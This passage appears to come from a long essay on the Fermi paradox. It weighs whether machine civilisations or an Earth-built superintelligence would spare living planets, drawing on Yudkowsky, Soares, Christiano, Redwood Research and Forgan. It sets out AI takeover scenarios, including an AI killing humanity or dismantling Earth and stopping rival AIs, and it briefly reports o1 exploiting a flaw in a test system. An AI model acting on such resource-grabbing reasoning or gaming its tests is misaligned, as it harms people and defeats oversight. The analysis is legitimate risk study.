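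Machines might instead simulate living planets. A civilisation with a star's full output has over two billion times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could probably run such simulations. A simulation would not reproduce the future of a real planet, because small errors in the starting data would grow. But if the civilisation only wanted to know how often evolution produces eyes or intelligence, it might learn more from many realistic simulations than from one real planet. In that case, it would have little reason to keep the original.

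### Whether a small cost is small enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a superintelligence built on Earth would leave humanity alone because the Solar System is so large. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't unless he has some reason to want you to have it.

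The law of comparative advantage seems to offer such a reason, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, making them takes the better producer 26 hours and the other 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade the surplus, the times fall to 25 and 45 hours.

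But the law assumes that both countries will continue to exist, so it does not show that trade is more profitable than taking the other country's land. Machines would gain more from trading with Earth than from taking its sunlight only if Earth used that light to produce something they valued more than whatever they could make with it. Earth's plants turn less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the planet into stored energy, so Earth seems unlikely to meet that condition with anything the machines could make themselves. A planet of microbes could not offer to trade.

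The argument also depends on an AI that would use nearly all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build persistent systems because those solve harder problems. In a 2024 security test he cites, the target software failed to start, and OpenAI's o1 model got the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test system. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work. It is still a prediction that such an AI would enclose the Sun, but the prediction matters here even if it is right about only some AIs.

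Soares argues that an indifferent AI could take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each yielded more energy than was needed to collect it. He also thinks it would want to stop humans from building a second superintelligence, which might become a serious rival.

In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The gain is so small that even a tiny preference for or against our survival would decide whether the AI killed us. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. Guarding against human rivals would also take few of a very powerful AI's resources. Christiano still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance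 of killing billions of people, mostly because of conflict or because the AI has other preferences incompatible with our survival.

Both sides accept that the AI must have some motive to spare us. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise compares how strongly an AI is motivated to keep humans alive with what it would cost. Let w be the largest share of its resources that an AI would give up to preserve life on a planet, and f the share that preserving it would cost. The AI spares the planet if

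w > f

If sparing Earth means giving up only sunlight, w needs to be only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the AI needs rock and has only the rocky planets, w must be about a half, so a slight concern for life would not be enough. Yudkowsky observes that if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before buying three billion things, and there are many more things than that to buy. A machine with a vast number of weak preferences might therefore have none strong enough to save Earth. Christiano replies that the civilisation that created an AI is not a random item among the things that AI might care about.

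An AI's slight concern for life might also fail to protect existing humans or the biosphere. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, but he thinks it might replace us with a version it preferred. An AI could also keep humans alive without keeping the biosphere. Eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts of food energy, or five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the AI could house them elsewhere and dismantle the planet.

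The argument that an AI might preserve us because aliens would pay for us has a similar weakness. Soares accepts that an AI could plausibly store records of human brains and sell them. But if buyers will accept records, the AI can make them and then use the planet.

As Yudkowsky says, machines would not necessarily spare life just because they would lose little by doing so. But if they would lose only energy, a tiny amount of concern for life would be enough. How often machines would have even that much concern is unknown.

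### An AI that starts on Earth

For an AI built on Earth, the planet is at first its only source of materials and energy. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that such an AI might use the oceans as coolant for its computers and turn Earth's matter into probes. Heating the oceans and boiling them away would absorb about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, almost 700 years' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that produced 1,000 times as much heat as that sunlight would boil the oceans away in about eight months, so their main benefit as coolant would be an early burst of growth.

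How much an early burst is worth depends on the cost of delay. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Light leaving today could eventually get to galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the distance, the share of reachable space lost in a year is about

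3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI by about a month, which would cost it one part in 66 billion.

The same delay could be a much greater disadvantage for an AI with competitors. If two rival AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, one that pauses for a month to protect the biosphere ends up half the size of the other. Life on the home planet is therefore in most danger when several AIs are fighting for control or one is still vulnerable to its makers.

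### A visitor with a whole system to choose from

A visitor from another star could gather materials from anywhere in a planetary system. Svozil (2019), in *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times*, argues that an advanced civilisation would have "very little to gain from conquering Earth", because human labour would be inefficient by its standards and robots could collect materials from uninhabited planets and rocks. Tipler's probes would start with asteroids and comets. The main asteroid belt has enough mass to build 800 million of Ivliev's ten-kilogram probes for every star in the Galaxy.

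A visitor that only wanted to copy itself and move on would therefore have almost no reason to touch Earth. It would also be under less pressure than an AI built here. Nobody on a planet of microbes could switch it off or build a rival, and under the strike-or-spare rule a visitor that stayed to watch could wait until something more dangerous evolved.

Abundant raw material elsewhere protects a living planet much less from a visitor that settles and keeps growing. Mercury, Venus and Mars together have about 2,400 times the mass of the asteroid belt, so an industry that doubled every century would use them up about 11 doublings, or 1,100 years, after it had used up the asteroids. Earth would then provide one more doubling. Tipler's argument from abundance works only if the machines stop growing, mine the Sun instead, or have some reason to preserve life.

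An AI built on Earth might spare us because it cares slightly about the people who made it, whose writings and behaviour shaped it. A visiting AI would have no such connection to us or to our microbes. How a machine civilisation treated its home planet therefore might not predict how it would treat other living planets. It could have destroyed its home planet in its first years and still ignore Earth, or have preserved its makers and later dismantled a planet full of alien life.

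## Whether every civilisation would have to show the same restraint

A civilisation that spares a living planet cannot protect it from others that would not. Any explanation of the Fermi paradox that relies on choice therefore seems to work only if every civilisation makes the same choice. Hart illustrated this objection with an invented example. The inhabitants of Vega III might have had good reasons not to visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have been keener, and the inhabitants of Procyon IV and Sirius II would have needed their own reasons to stay away.

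Jason Wright and colleagues quote this passage in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). They add that supposing only a few civilisations have ever existed would not save such an explanation, because it would mean accepting Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

If each of N civilisations independently holds back with probability p, the chance that all of them do is pᴺ. Even if p is 99%, at least one of 1,000 civilisations would almost certainly not hold back. For an even chance that all 1,000 do, p must be about 99.93%, and for a million civilisations it must be about 99.99993%.

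Each civilisation also has to keep to its choice. Suppose a civilisation reconsiders every 1,000 years, with a 0.1% chance of changing its mind each time. It has a 37% chance of keeping the same policy for a million years, and the chance that ten such civilisations all do so is about 0.005%.

Even a single civilisation contains many groups that might choose differently. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, list some that might want to leave, including space enthusiasts, religious movements, criminals and oppressed minorities. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, more of these groups can launch their own probes. If ten civilisations had 100 such groups each, all 1,000 groups would have to make the same choice.

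### When the choices are linked

These calculations treat every choice as independent, but civilisations might share a tendency that comes from the nature of intelligence or technology. Suppose that p is the same for all of them and that we don't know its value. If its probability density is 99p⁹⁸, its average is 99%, and the chance that all N civilisations hold back is

99 / (99 + N)

A common cause that restrains every civilisation, such as a danger they all discover in time, would be a stronger link. In the last column of the table, such a cause has a 10% chance of existing. If it doesn't exist, each civilisation independently has a 99% chance of holding back.

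| Civilisations | Independent choices | Shared but unknown tendency | 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 million | effectively 0 | 0.01% | 10% |

In a crowded galaxy, the chance that every civilisation holds back is roughly the chance that a common cause restrains them all. Anyone who defends such an explanation needs a reason to think such a cause exists. Sandberg and colleagues complain that people usually propose explanations of this kind because they would account for the silence, not because they are plausible in their own right.

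Civilisations could also influence each other. If 1,000 of them belonged to three groups, each with a single policy, only three choices would matter, and the chance that all three groups held back would be 97%.

### One club or many cliques

The idea that the first civilisation might guide all later ones towards a common culture comes from Hair, who estimated in 2011 that the first one could have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether each civilisation could pass this culture on to the next. For each successive pair, he calculated

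H = c²t² − d²

where t is the time between their appearances, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilisation can arrive before the later one is able to receive it. If H is negative, the later civilisation develops its own customs first, and the chain of culture breaks.

Forgan placed between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy, 23,000 to 29,000 light years out. The times at which they appeared followed a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years in the main version. He ran each version 10,000 times and found that the chain broke repeatedly. It also broke in two more detailed simulations, including one in which complex life was rare. Forgan concluded that a single culture could cover the Galaxy only if a very long-lived early civilisation repaired the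 breaks.

This conclusion seems too strong because the paper appears to contain a unit error. It converts an H of about 2,000 into a head start of roughly 50 million years, but at the true speed of light the head start is about 150,000 years. If the simulations contain the same error, light travels about 300 times too slowly in them.

We can estimate the correct result for the ring. Light takes 33,000 years on average to travel between two random points in it. If σ is the standard deviation of the dates of appearance and D is this average travel time, the expected number of breaks is about

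N²D / (2σ√π)

This gives an average of 0.06 breaks for 100 civilisations, 6 for 1,000 and about 600 for 10,000. Distance would leave a chain of 100 intact about 94% of the time, but would almost always break one of 1,000 or more. However, 100 civilisations would appear tens of millions of years apart, so each would have to last that long to influence the next.

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, took civilisations' lifetimes into account. He spread them over a wider ring, about 20,000 to 33,000 light years from the galactic centre, and ran the model 30 times for each combination of settings. The earliest civilisation leads the first group. Any other civilisation joins if the leader's signal arrives before that civilisation emerges and while both can still communicate. The earliest civilisation left out then leads a second group, and so on.

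When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and their dates of appearance had a standard deviation of 1 million years, the number of groups levelled off at about three once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, nearly every civilisation formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilisations. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single group formed only when the average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. Forgan's overall conclusion is stricter, requiring all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and appear close together in time, which he thinks unlikely.

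He also reports that one ancient, long-lived civilisation would not unite the Galaxy. But this can be true only if the other civilisations appear soon after it. Light crosses the ring in about 65,000 years, so a civilisation that survived could reach any that appeared more than 65,000 years after it did. In Fogg's interdict hypothesis, the first civilisations had billions of years to do this.

Forgan groups civilisations by contact and assumes that contact produces agreement, but a civilisation could receive a message without obeying it. He accepts that separate groups might later merge, or that one might impose its rules on the others by political or military means. The European Space Agency's *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a project that would use game theory to simulate competition and cooperation between spreading populations, which most current models leave out.

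### A rule with an enforcer

If one power can enforce a rule, the others do not have to agree with it. Suppose each civilisation has a probability a of holding back voluntarily, and an enforcer stops a share s of those that do not. The chance that nobody breaks the rule is

[1 − (1 − a)(1 − s)]ᴺ

Suppose each of 1,000 civilisations has a 99% chance of choosing not to expand, and an enforcer has a 99% chance of stopping each one that tries. The chance that none of them expands is then about 90%, compared with 0.004% without the enforcer. If every civilisation wanted to expand, the enforcer would need a 99.93% chance of stopping each one to have a 50% chance of stopping them all.

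Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a first arrival might achieve this by putting probes throughout the region, programmed to prevent anyone else from building probes. A single decision-maker could set the program once and make it unchangeable, so later civilisations would not need to share its values. But the first arrival would need a lasting advantage over newcomers. A head start of 300 million years would help, since Tipler's probes could cross the Galaxy in about 4 million years.

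A civilisation with no use for more space might still expand, either to stop its own dissidents from escaping or to stop a rival from taking everything first. The other civilisations would then stay at home only because one had quietly spread everywhere.

### Hanson's objections to nature preserves

Hanson accepts that some groups might keep a few living planets as sources of information, but he doubts that they would leave most places untouched. They should learn less from each additional preserve. Groups that used more of their resources would have an advantage over those that didn't, and keeping out poachers would take a lot of resources because space is so vast.

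If a civilisation wants only an average, each extra planet soon adds little information. The error in an average from k independent planets is proportional to 1/√k, so the millionth planet reduces it by only about one part in two million. A civilisation looking for rare events, such as an unusual kind of mind, would have more reason to keep a large collection.

Using living planets would also give a group little competitive advantage. On the earlier estimate, a group that dismantled every living planet in the Galaxy would gain only about 0.05% more rock. That might decide a contest between almost equal rivals, but probably not many others.

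Poachers are a more serious problem, because guards have to stop them everywhere, every time. But a guard already in the system could build defences from local asteroids. If it had 1,000 times the industrial capacity of an intruder and both grew at the same rate, it would keep that advantage. The guard would still have to notice the intruder before the intruder could hide and grow.

Hanson's objections are much stronger against a preserve that includes the surrounding sky. To keep the Galaxy looking natural, the keepers would have to give up most of its energy and matter, not just 0.05% of its rock. Competition would strongly favour anyone who broke the rule. Such a preserve is therefore more plausible if its keepers have little use for those resources.

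### Would machines reach the same conclusion?

Machines might agree without being forced to if advanced reasoning led them all to the same policy. Vallstrom's *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that old societies may give way to superintelligent AIs because the AIs are fitter. If evolution favours cooperative AIs, as Vallstrom argues, civilisations that began very differently could end up with similar machines.

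This might explain why machines avoid fighting each other, but their cooperation would not necessarily protect anyone else. They could divide up the Galaxy peacefully and use every living planet in it. If Bostrom is right that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final aim, better reasoning would not give them the same aims. The instrumental goals they would most likely share include gathering resources, which works against restraint.

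Machine civilisations might all show restraint because they agree about facts. If self-replicating probes were likely to destroy their makers, every competent machine might discover this and refuse to build them. For this to explain universal restraint, the danger would have to be real, and controls such as limiting the number of copies would have to be inadequate for every civilisation.

Armstrong and Sandberg think that explanations that depend on civilisations converging on the same policy may be hard to believe. Every group within every civilisation would have to adopt that policy, including groups that never had any contact with each other.

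### Whether copies keep the same aims

An enforcer made of billions of copies would also have to keep those copies in agreement. Storing their instructions accurately should be the easy part. As the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) points out, computers can compare spare copies of a program and use error-correcting codes, which makes mutations far rarer than in living things.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) develops Tipler's idea that a faulty copy should fail completely. A probe could calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on its whole program, and not start if the number was wrong. A random error would have about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing a 256-bit checksum, so a fault in the checking equipment is much more likely.

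According to the same paper, the human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. That is about 30,000 times the number of copies needed to put one probe at every star in the Galaxy. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because cancer can begin with a single cell.

Physical parts may be harder to copy than programs. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that slightly inaccurate machines build even less accurate ones, until the probes stop working. He claims this would happen with any optimal design, given finite resources and lifespans. If he is right, every civilisation would have only a small sphere of probes around it, even if none chose restraint.

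Life on Earth has copied itself with imperfect parts for about 4 billion years because natural selection removes copies that work badly. Probes could likewise keep working by testing their copies and discarding the bad ones. But if the tests checked only whether a copy could reproduce, they would also favour any change that helped it spread.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, including how long they stay in one place and how many new craft they launch. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this assumes many short hops. In their own scheme, at most two rounds of copying separate the original civilisation from all its colonies, which leaves little opportunity for selection. Even over short hops, a line of probes that travelled 1% faster than the rest would be only about 500 light years ahead after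 50,000 light years. Reflective Disequilibrium adds that the expansion of the universe limits how far any wave of settlers can go, and therefore how much selection can change the settlers.

A civilisation could still build just as many copies in fewer generations. If it builds 300 billion probes and they fail independently, each probe's chance of going wrong must be below about one in 430 billion to give a 50% chance that none does. A few failures would matter less if the other probes could find and destroy them.

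Even a perfect copy may change its aims later if it can learn. Two machines with the same program could learn different things around different stars and disagree about whether a strange chemical system is alive. A fixed program would avoid some of this, but it might respond badly to situations its designers did not foresee.

Identical copies also share their faults. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, expect this kind of danger to dominate once a system has enough backups. One probe in a varied group may eventually break a rule about living planets, but identical probes may all break it at once.

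### Millions of other galaxies

So far, N has included only civilisations in our own galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation able to spread between stars could also spread between galaxies, since the main difference is a longer wait. They imagine machines that take Mercury apart in 31 years and use its material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch two fusion-powered probes towards each of some 760 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator.

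If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes, the launch would need about 11,400 years of sunlight, still a short time for a civilisation that lasts millions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of the plan are their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies. Ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

They then calculated how many galaxies could have sent probes here by now. If each galaxy had the probability in the last column below of launching probes toward us, there would be an even chance that none had done so.

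| Launch date and speed | Galaxies within range | Highest chance of a launch per galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago, 50% of light speed | 263,000 | one in 380,000 |
| 2 billion years ago, 50% | 2.6 million | one in 3.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago, 80% | 245 million | one in 350 million |
| 5 billion years ago, 99% | 388 million | one in 560 million |

Kipping's simpler model gives even smaller numbers for replicators that travel at almost the speed of light. They would already fill half the universe if only one galaxy in a billion, or about one star in 10²⁰, had ever produced them. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) remarks that it would make no difference if all the other civilisations decided not to build such probes.

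The apparent emptiness of other galaxies is also a problem for the view that we are alone, because intelligent life must then be rare enough to leave millions of galaxies empty, not just one. But the rate at which life begins is so uncertain that it could easily be low enough. It is harder to see why civilisations in millions of galaxies would all choose restraint.

The calculation doesn't rule out probes that reached our galaxy and stayed inconspicuous. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could take over the cosmos discreetly with only slightly more effort than it would need to do so openly. But all the civilisations that reached us would have to be discreet, or one of them would have to control the rest.

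### Explanations that need only one actor

The dark forest and berserker hypotheses need only one hunter, but it has to be extremely reliable. If 1,000 civilisations tried to expand and the hunter had a 99% chance of stopping each one, it would have a 0.004% chance of stopping them all. Fear could make its task easier by keeping other civilisations hidden. If 990 hid and only ten tried to expand, it would have a 90% chance of stopping all ten.

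Armstrong and Sandberg think their results make deadly probes a less likely explanation, because putting probes everywhere would take so few resources that the probes would rarely miss a young civilisation. Yet we still exist, and we do not seem to live anywhere special. The hypothesis could still be true if the probes tolerate us for now, but they would then have to apply the same threshold for attack around every star.

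Berezin's first expander has the easiest task, because it can prevent rivals from evolving if it begins early enough and uses or occupies the planets where they would have appeared. It then doesn't have to find other civilisations or reach agreement with them. If any of its machines spare living planets, new civilisations can arise there, and it will need some way to stop them from expanding too.

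## Evidence from Earth and the Solar System

If machines have treated living planets in any consistent way, Earth and the rest of the Solar System should show evidence of it. Machines that use planets as raw material would probably have started on the asteroids and left obvious gaps. Machines that destroy life would have ended it here once it met whatever condition triggers them. Machines that preserve or watch life would have left Earth intact, perhaps with a probe nearby. Machines with no interest in life might have left old hardware almost anywhere. If the Galaxy is empty, we should find Earth undisturbed and no hardware.

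### A long and visible history of life

*Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth* (Kaltenegger and Faherty, 2021) cites isotopic evidence that life on Earth began by about 3.8 to 3.5 billion years ago. Life has survived here ever since. The air has contained oxygen for about 2.4 billion years. Oxygen reacts with rock and volcanic gases and would run out if living things did not replace it. An astronomer who found oxygen together with a gas such as methane would have good reason to suspect life.

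Suppose a destroyer D light years away sends a craft as soon as it sees such a sign. The light takes D years to reach it, and a craft moving at a fraction β of light speed takes D/β years to get here. If Earth has shown the sign for T years, the craft can have arrived by now only if it started within

D = T / (1 + 1/β)

light years. The table ignores the expansion of space.

| Sign | Visible for | Farthest start at light speed | Farthest start at a tenth of light speed |
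|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 2.4 billion years | 1.2 billion light years | 220 million light years |
| Farming | 12,000 years | 6,000 light years | 1,100 light years |
| Industrial air pollution | about 240 years | 120 light years | 22 light years |
| Strong radio signals | about 90 years | 45 light years | 8 or 9 light years |

A craft travelling at a tenth of light speed could have reached Earth from the far side of the Galaxy within 1.1 million years of the first oxygen signal leaving Earth. Earth's oxygen has been detectable for some 2,000 times that long. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against any long-established destroyer in our galaxy that attacks life as soon as it detects it.

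Our survival since the invention of radio is much weaker evidence. The star catalogue that Kaltenegger and Faherty used lists about 302,000 stars within 326 light years. If these stars are evenly spread, only about 800 are within 45 light years, out of some 300 billion in the Galaxy. A destroyer that waits for radio signals could be at nearly any of the others and still be unaware of us. Berserkers already in the Solar System would have noticed us, but they might be waiting for something more threatening than radio.

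Brin's essay *Xenology* uses the fossil record to argue against past visits to Earth. For about two billion years Earth had only simple microbes, and visitors who were careless with their rubbish would have changed the whole history of life. This is a good argument against visits by living crews, but it has little force against machines, because a probe built in a vacuum from asteroid metal need not carry any microbes.

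### Who could have seen Earth

One way to study a planet's air is to observe the planet as it passes in front of its star, when some of the starlight travels through the atmosphere on its way to the telescope. Observers can see Earth pass in front of the Sun only from a strip of sky about half a degree wide, which contains about one star in 200.

Stars drift in and out of this strip. Kaltenegger and Faherty used measurements from the Gaia space telescope to trace the motions of stars within 326 light years over 10,000 years. They found that observers at 1,715 of these stars could have seen Earth cross the Sun at some time in the past 5,000 years, and that another 319 stars will enter the strip in the next 5,000. Ross 128, 11 light years away, was in the strip for about 2,200 years and left around 900 years ago. Teegarden's Star, which has two planets of about Earth's mass, will enter around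 2050. Human radio signals have reached 75 of the 2,034 stars.

If stars have always entered the strip at the rate expected for the next 5,000 years, stars within 326 light years have entered it about 150 million times since oxygen appeared, though some may have entered more than once. If one in 10 million of these entries had brought a civilisation that attacked living planets on sight, Earth would have been exposed to attack about 15 times. A civilisation with telescopes much better than ours could also photograph Earth directly from outside the strip.

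### Why survival proves less than it seems to

It is tempting to turn Earth's survival into a limit on how often something sterilises living planets. If this happens at random at an average rate r, the chance that a planet escapes for a time T is e^(−rT). For Earth to have had at least a 5% chance of lasting 4 billion years, r must satisfy

e^(−4r) ≥ 0.05, so r ≤ 0.75

per billion years. By the usual statistical standard, we could then say with 95% confidence that sterilisations happen less than about 0.75 times per billion years.

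But the selection effect applies here too, as survivorship bias. Imagine two universes, each with a million living planets. In the first, the rate is 0.1 per billion years, and about 670,000 planets keep their life for 4 billion years. In the second, the rate is 3 per billion years, and only about six do. If observers take 4 billion years to evolve, those on the six planets will find the same unbroken record of life as those on the 670,000, but would be wrong to conclude that their universe is safe. Kipping's disputed weighting by number of observers would favour the safer universe by about 100,000 to one.

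In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark looked for limits free of this bias. They were mostly concerned with disasters in physics, such as particles that could convert ordinary matter into something deadly, but their list of dangers includes "a hostile space-colonizing robot race".

The first evidence comes from objects whose destruction would not have prevented us from existing. For example, nothing has turned any of the Sun's other planets into a black hole, and we could have evolved even if something had. Life on Earth would probably also have survived if machines had dismantled the asteroid belt and spared only the living planet. No machines appear to have done this in 4.6 billion years, which limits the arrival rate of such machines to at most about 0.65 per billion years at 95% confidence. The limit does not cover machines that would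 have taken Earth as well, or berserkers that ignore lifeless worlds.

For dangers that leave no such evidence, they used Earth's date of formation. Suppose something permanently sterilises whole regions of space at random, once every τ years on average. A region must then escape from the Big Bang until observers appear in it. Planets that form early need less luck, so if sterilisation is frequent, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, the formation dates that observers find should be distributed as

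f(t) e^(−t/τ)

The time that observers take to evolve does not affect the comparison, because under these assumptions it reduces every planet's chances equally. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ is 1 billion years, Earth's region was 1.7% as likely to last long enough for observers to evolve as that of a similar planet formed 4.1 billion years earlier. If τ is 10 billion years, it was 66% as likely.

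Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of how habitable planets formed over time and concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The 95% bound means fewer than 0.4 sterilisations per billion years, or less than a one-in-25-million chance per century.

### Does the limit apply to deliberate destruction?

Physicist Adrian Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* points out that Earth's formation date is informative only if the danger also acts before a planet exists. Some dangers, such as asteroid impacts, threaten a planet only after it forms. If such a danger is constant, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting 4 billion years, so Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the danger's size. Kent thought hostile robots would be more likely to go to existing planets than to wait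 for ages in case a new one formed.

Kent is right about machines that strike and move on, but other machines would stay. The grabby civilisations in Hanson's model keep the regions they take, and berserkers could leave a guard at every star. Either could stop a later planet from ever producing observers, which is the kind of danger the formula describes.

Even then, the formula assumes that the danger has been constant since the Big Bang. Machines need someone to build them, so they would have become more common over time. If takeovers began only a billion years ago, at a rate of one per region every billion years, about 37% of regions would still be untouched, and it would not be surprising to find ourselves on a late planet.

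The limit does not apply to machines that wait for technology to appear before attacking. Tegmark and Bostrom restrict it to dangers unrelated to what humans do, which excludes an attack provoked by our radio signals or starships. We can therefore learn something from Earth's long past about machines that destroy life or occupy planets permanently, but almost nothing about what might happen once we launch our own probes.

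### How long traces last on Earth

Machines could have landed here, worked for a while and left. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank examine a related question, whether we could tell if an industrial civilisation had lived on Earth millions of years before ours. They do not suggest that one did, and took the name from a race of reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*.

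The 2018 paper "The Silurian Hypothesis" concluded that we would probably find no objects or fossils from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old. The oldest large surface still exposed on land, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface, and geologists have seen only a tiny fraction of older surfaces. The few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons amount to a handful of animals for every 100,000 years, so a species that had existed only as long as ours could be missing from the fossil record.

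Chemical traces should last longer and spread more widely. Burning fossil fuels changes the ratio of carbon isotopes in the sea, and fertilisers do the same for nitrogen. Industry also spreads metals and plastics. Some synthetic molecules come in both left-handed and right-handed forms, whereas living things usually make only one. But sediment builds up on the deep sea floor at a few centimetres per thousand years at best, so our industrial age may leave a layer only a few centimetres thick, and many of its features would resemble those of a natural episode of rapid warming. Sea-floor sediment survives only from the past 170 million years or so, because older crust has sunk back into the Earth.

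If machines visited Earth at a random time in the past 4 billion years, there is about a 0.1% chance that the visit was recent enough for us to expect to find objects, and about a 4% chance that any sea-floor sediment from that time survives. A few probes would also leave far less pollution than a civilisation. The lack of alien ruins on Earth is therefore very weak evidence against brief visits, though it counts against a large settlement that lasted into recent times.

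An unusual deposit can also have a natural cause. In 1972, scientists found that uranium from Oklo in Gabon had lost some of its uranium-235, as fuel does in a nuclear reactor. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some speculated about an ancient civilisation until further study showed that the ore had become a natural reactor. This could happen only in the distant past, when uranium contained more of the isotope. The same loss in much younger ore would be very hard to explain naturally.

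In *Xenology*, Brin raises the possibility that settlers arrived around 70 million years ago and helped to kill off the dinosaurs. He calls the evidence tenuous and suggests that shifting continents could have destroyed the settlers' cities. Some sea-floor sediment of that age survives, so searching it for the chemical traces that Schmidt and Frank describe could test the idea. Brin thinks the decisive evidence would be among the asteroids, where neither weather nor moving continents would have erased it.

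### How much of the Solar System we have searched

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how confident a failed search should make us. They considered uncrewed probes between 1 and 10 metres across that make no attempt to hide. Let p be the probability, before the search, that such a probe is in some region, and s the share of the region that we have examined in enough detail to see it. If we find nothing, the probability becomes

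p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

They mostly used a starting probability of 50%. The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on that choice.

| Region | Share searched, as estimated in 2011 | Remaining chance of a probe, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70–100% | 0–23% | 0–0.3% |
| Moon | at most 50% | at least 33% | at least 0.5% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at least 47% | at least 0.9% |
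| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt | at most 0.1% | about 50% | about 1% |

Nobody has a good basis for choosing either starting value, but the calculation shows that searches beyond the Moon have hardly changed the odds. Someone who thought in 1950 that there was likely a probe in the asteroid belt had no reason to think it much less likely in 2011.

Spacecraft have since sent back more images, but few are sharp enough to show a small probe. Vidal and colleagues list resolutions of about 250 metres for Mercury, a kilometre for Venus and 10 kilometres for the moons of Uranus. For Mars they give 1 metre over 1% of the surface and 100 metres over the rest. On most of these maps, a probe ten metres long would be far smaller than a single pixel.

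The Moon is the main exception, because NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph details half a metre across. Its pictures show the Apollo landers and the astronauts' tracks. But at half a metre per pixel, the whole surface comes to about 150 trillion pixels, and a person viewing a million every second would need almost five years to see them all. Computer programs have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site, but according to Vidal and colleagues, no one has yet done a systematic search.

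A search might also photograph a probe without recognising it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note that a ten-metre satellite and a ten-metre boulder would look alike from orbit, and suggest checking for odd temperatures or minerals as well. People also see patterns that are not there. Some writers have pointed to angular shapes in Paracelsus C, a crater on the Moon's far side, but Vidal and colleagues think the shapes are most likely natural. If a search would recognise only a fraction q of the probes it photographed, s in the formula becomes qs. For probes as small as Ivliev's, at ten kilograms, q could be close to zero even on the Moon.

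These figures are good evidence against large, visible projects, such as cities on the Moon or the removal of a planet, but they leave quiet expansion almost untested. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) points out that even if a search found an artefact in the Solar System, it might come from an earlier species that evolved here, perhaps on Earth, rather than from another star.

### Lurkers near Earth

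In *Looking for Lurkers*, the physicist James Benford (2019) proposes searching for hidden robotic observers, which he calls "lurkers", on the small bodies that orbit the Sun in the same time as Earth and come close to us every year. These co-orbital objects would be better places to watch Earth from than the distant asteroids. They would give a probe a firm anchor, raw materials, cover and more sunlight than the asteroid belt.

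Benford thinks the Moon is less promising. Half of it is always dark, so a solar-powered probe would have to store energy. He also argues that a probe open to contact would already have answered our signals to spacecraft there, but that argument doesn't apply to a probe that deliberately stays silent.

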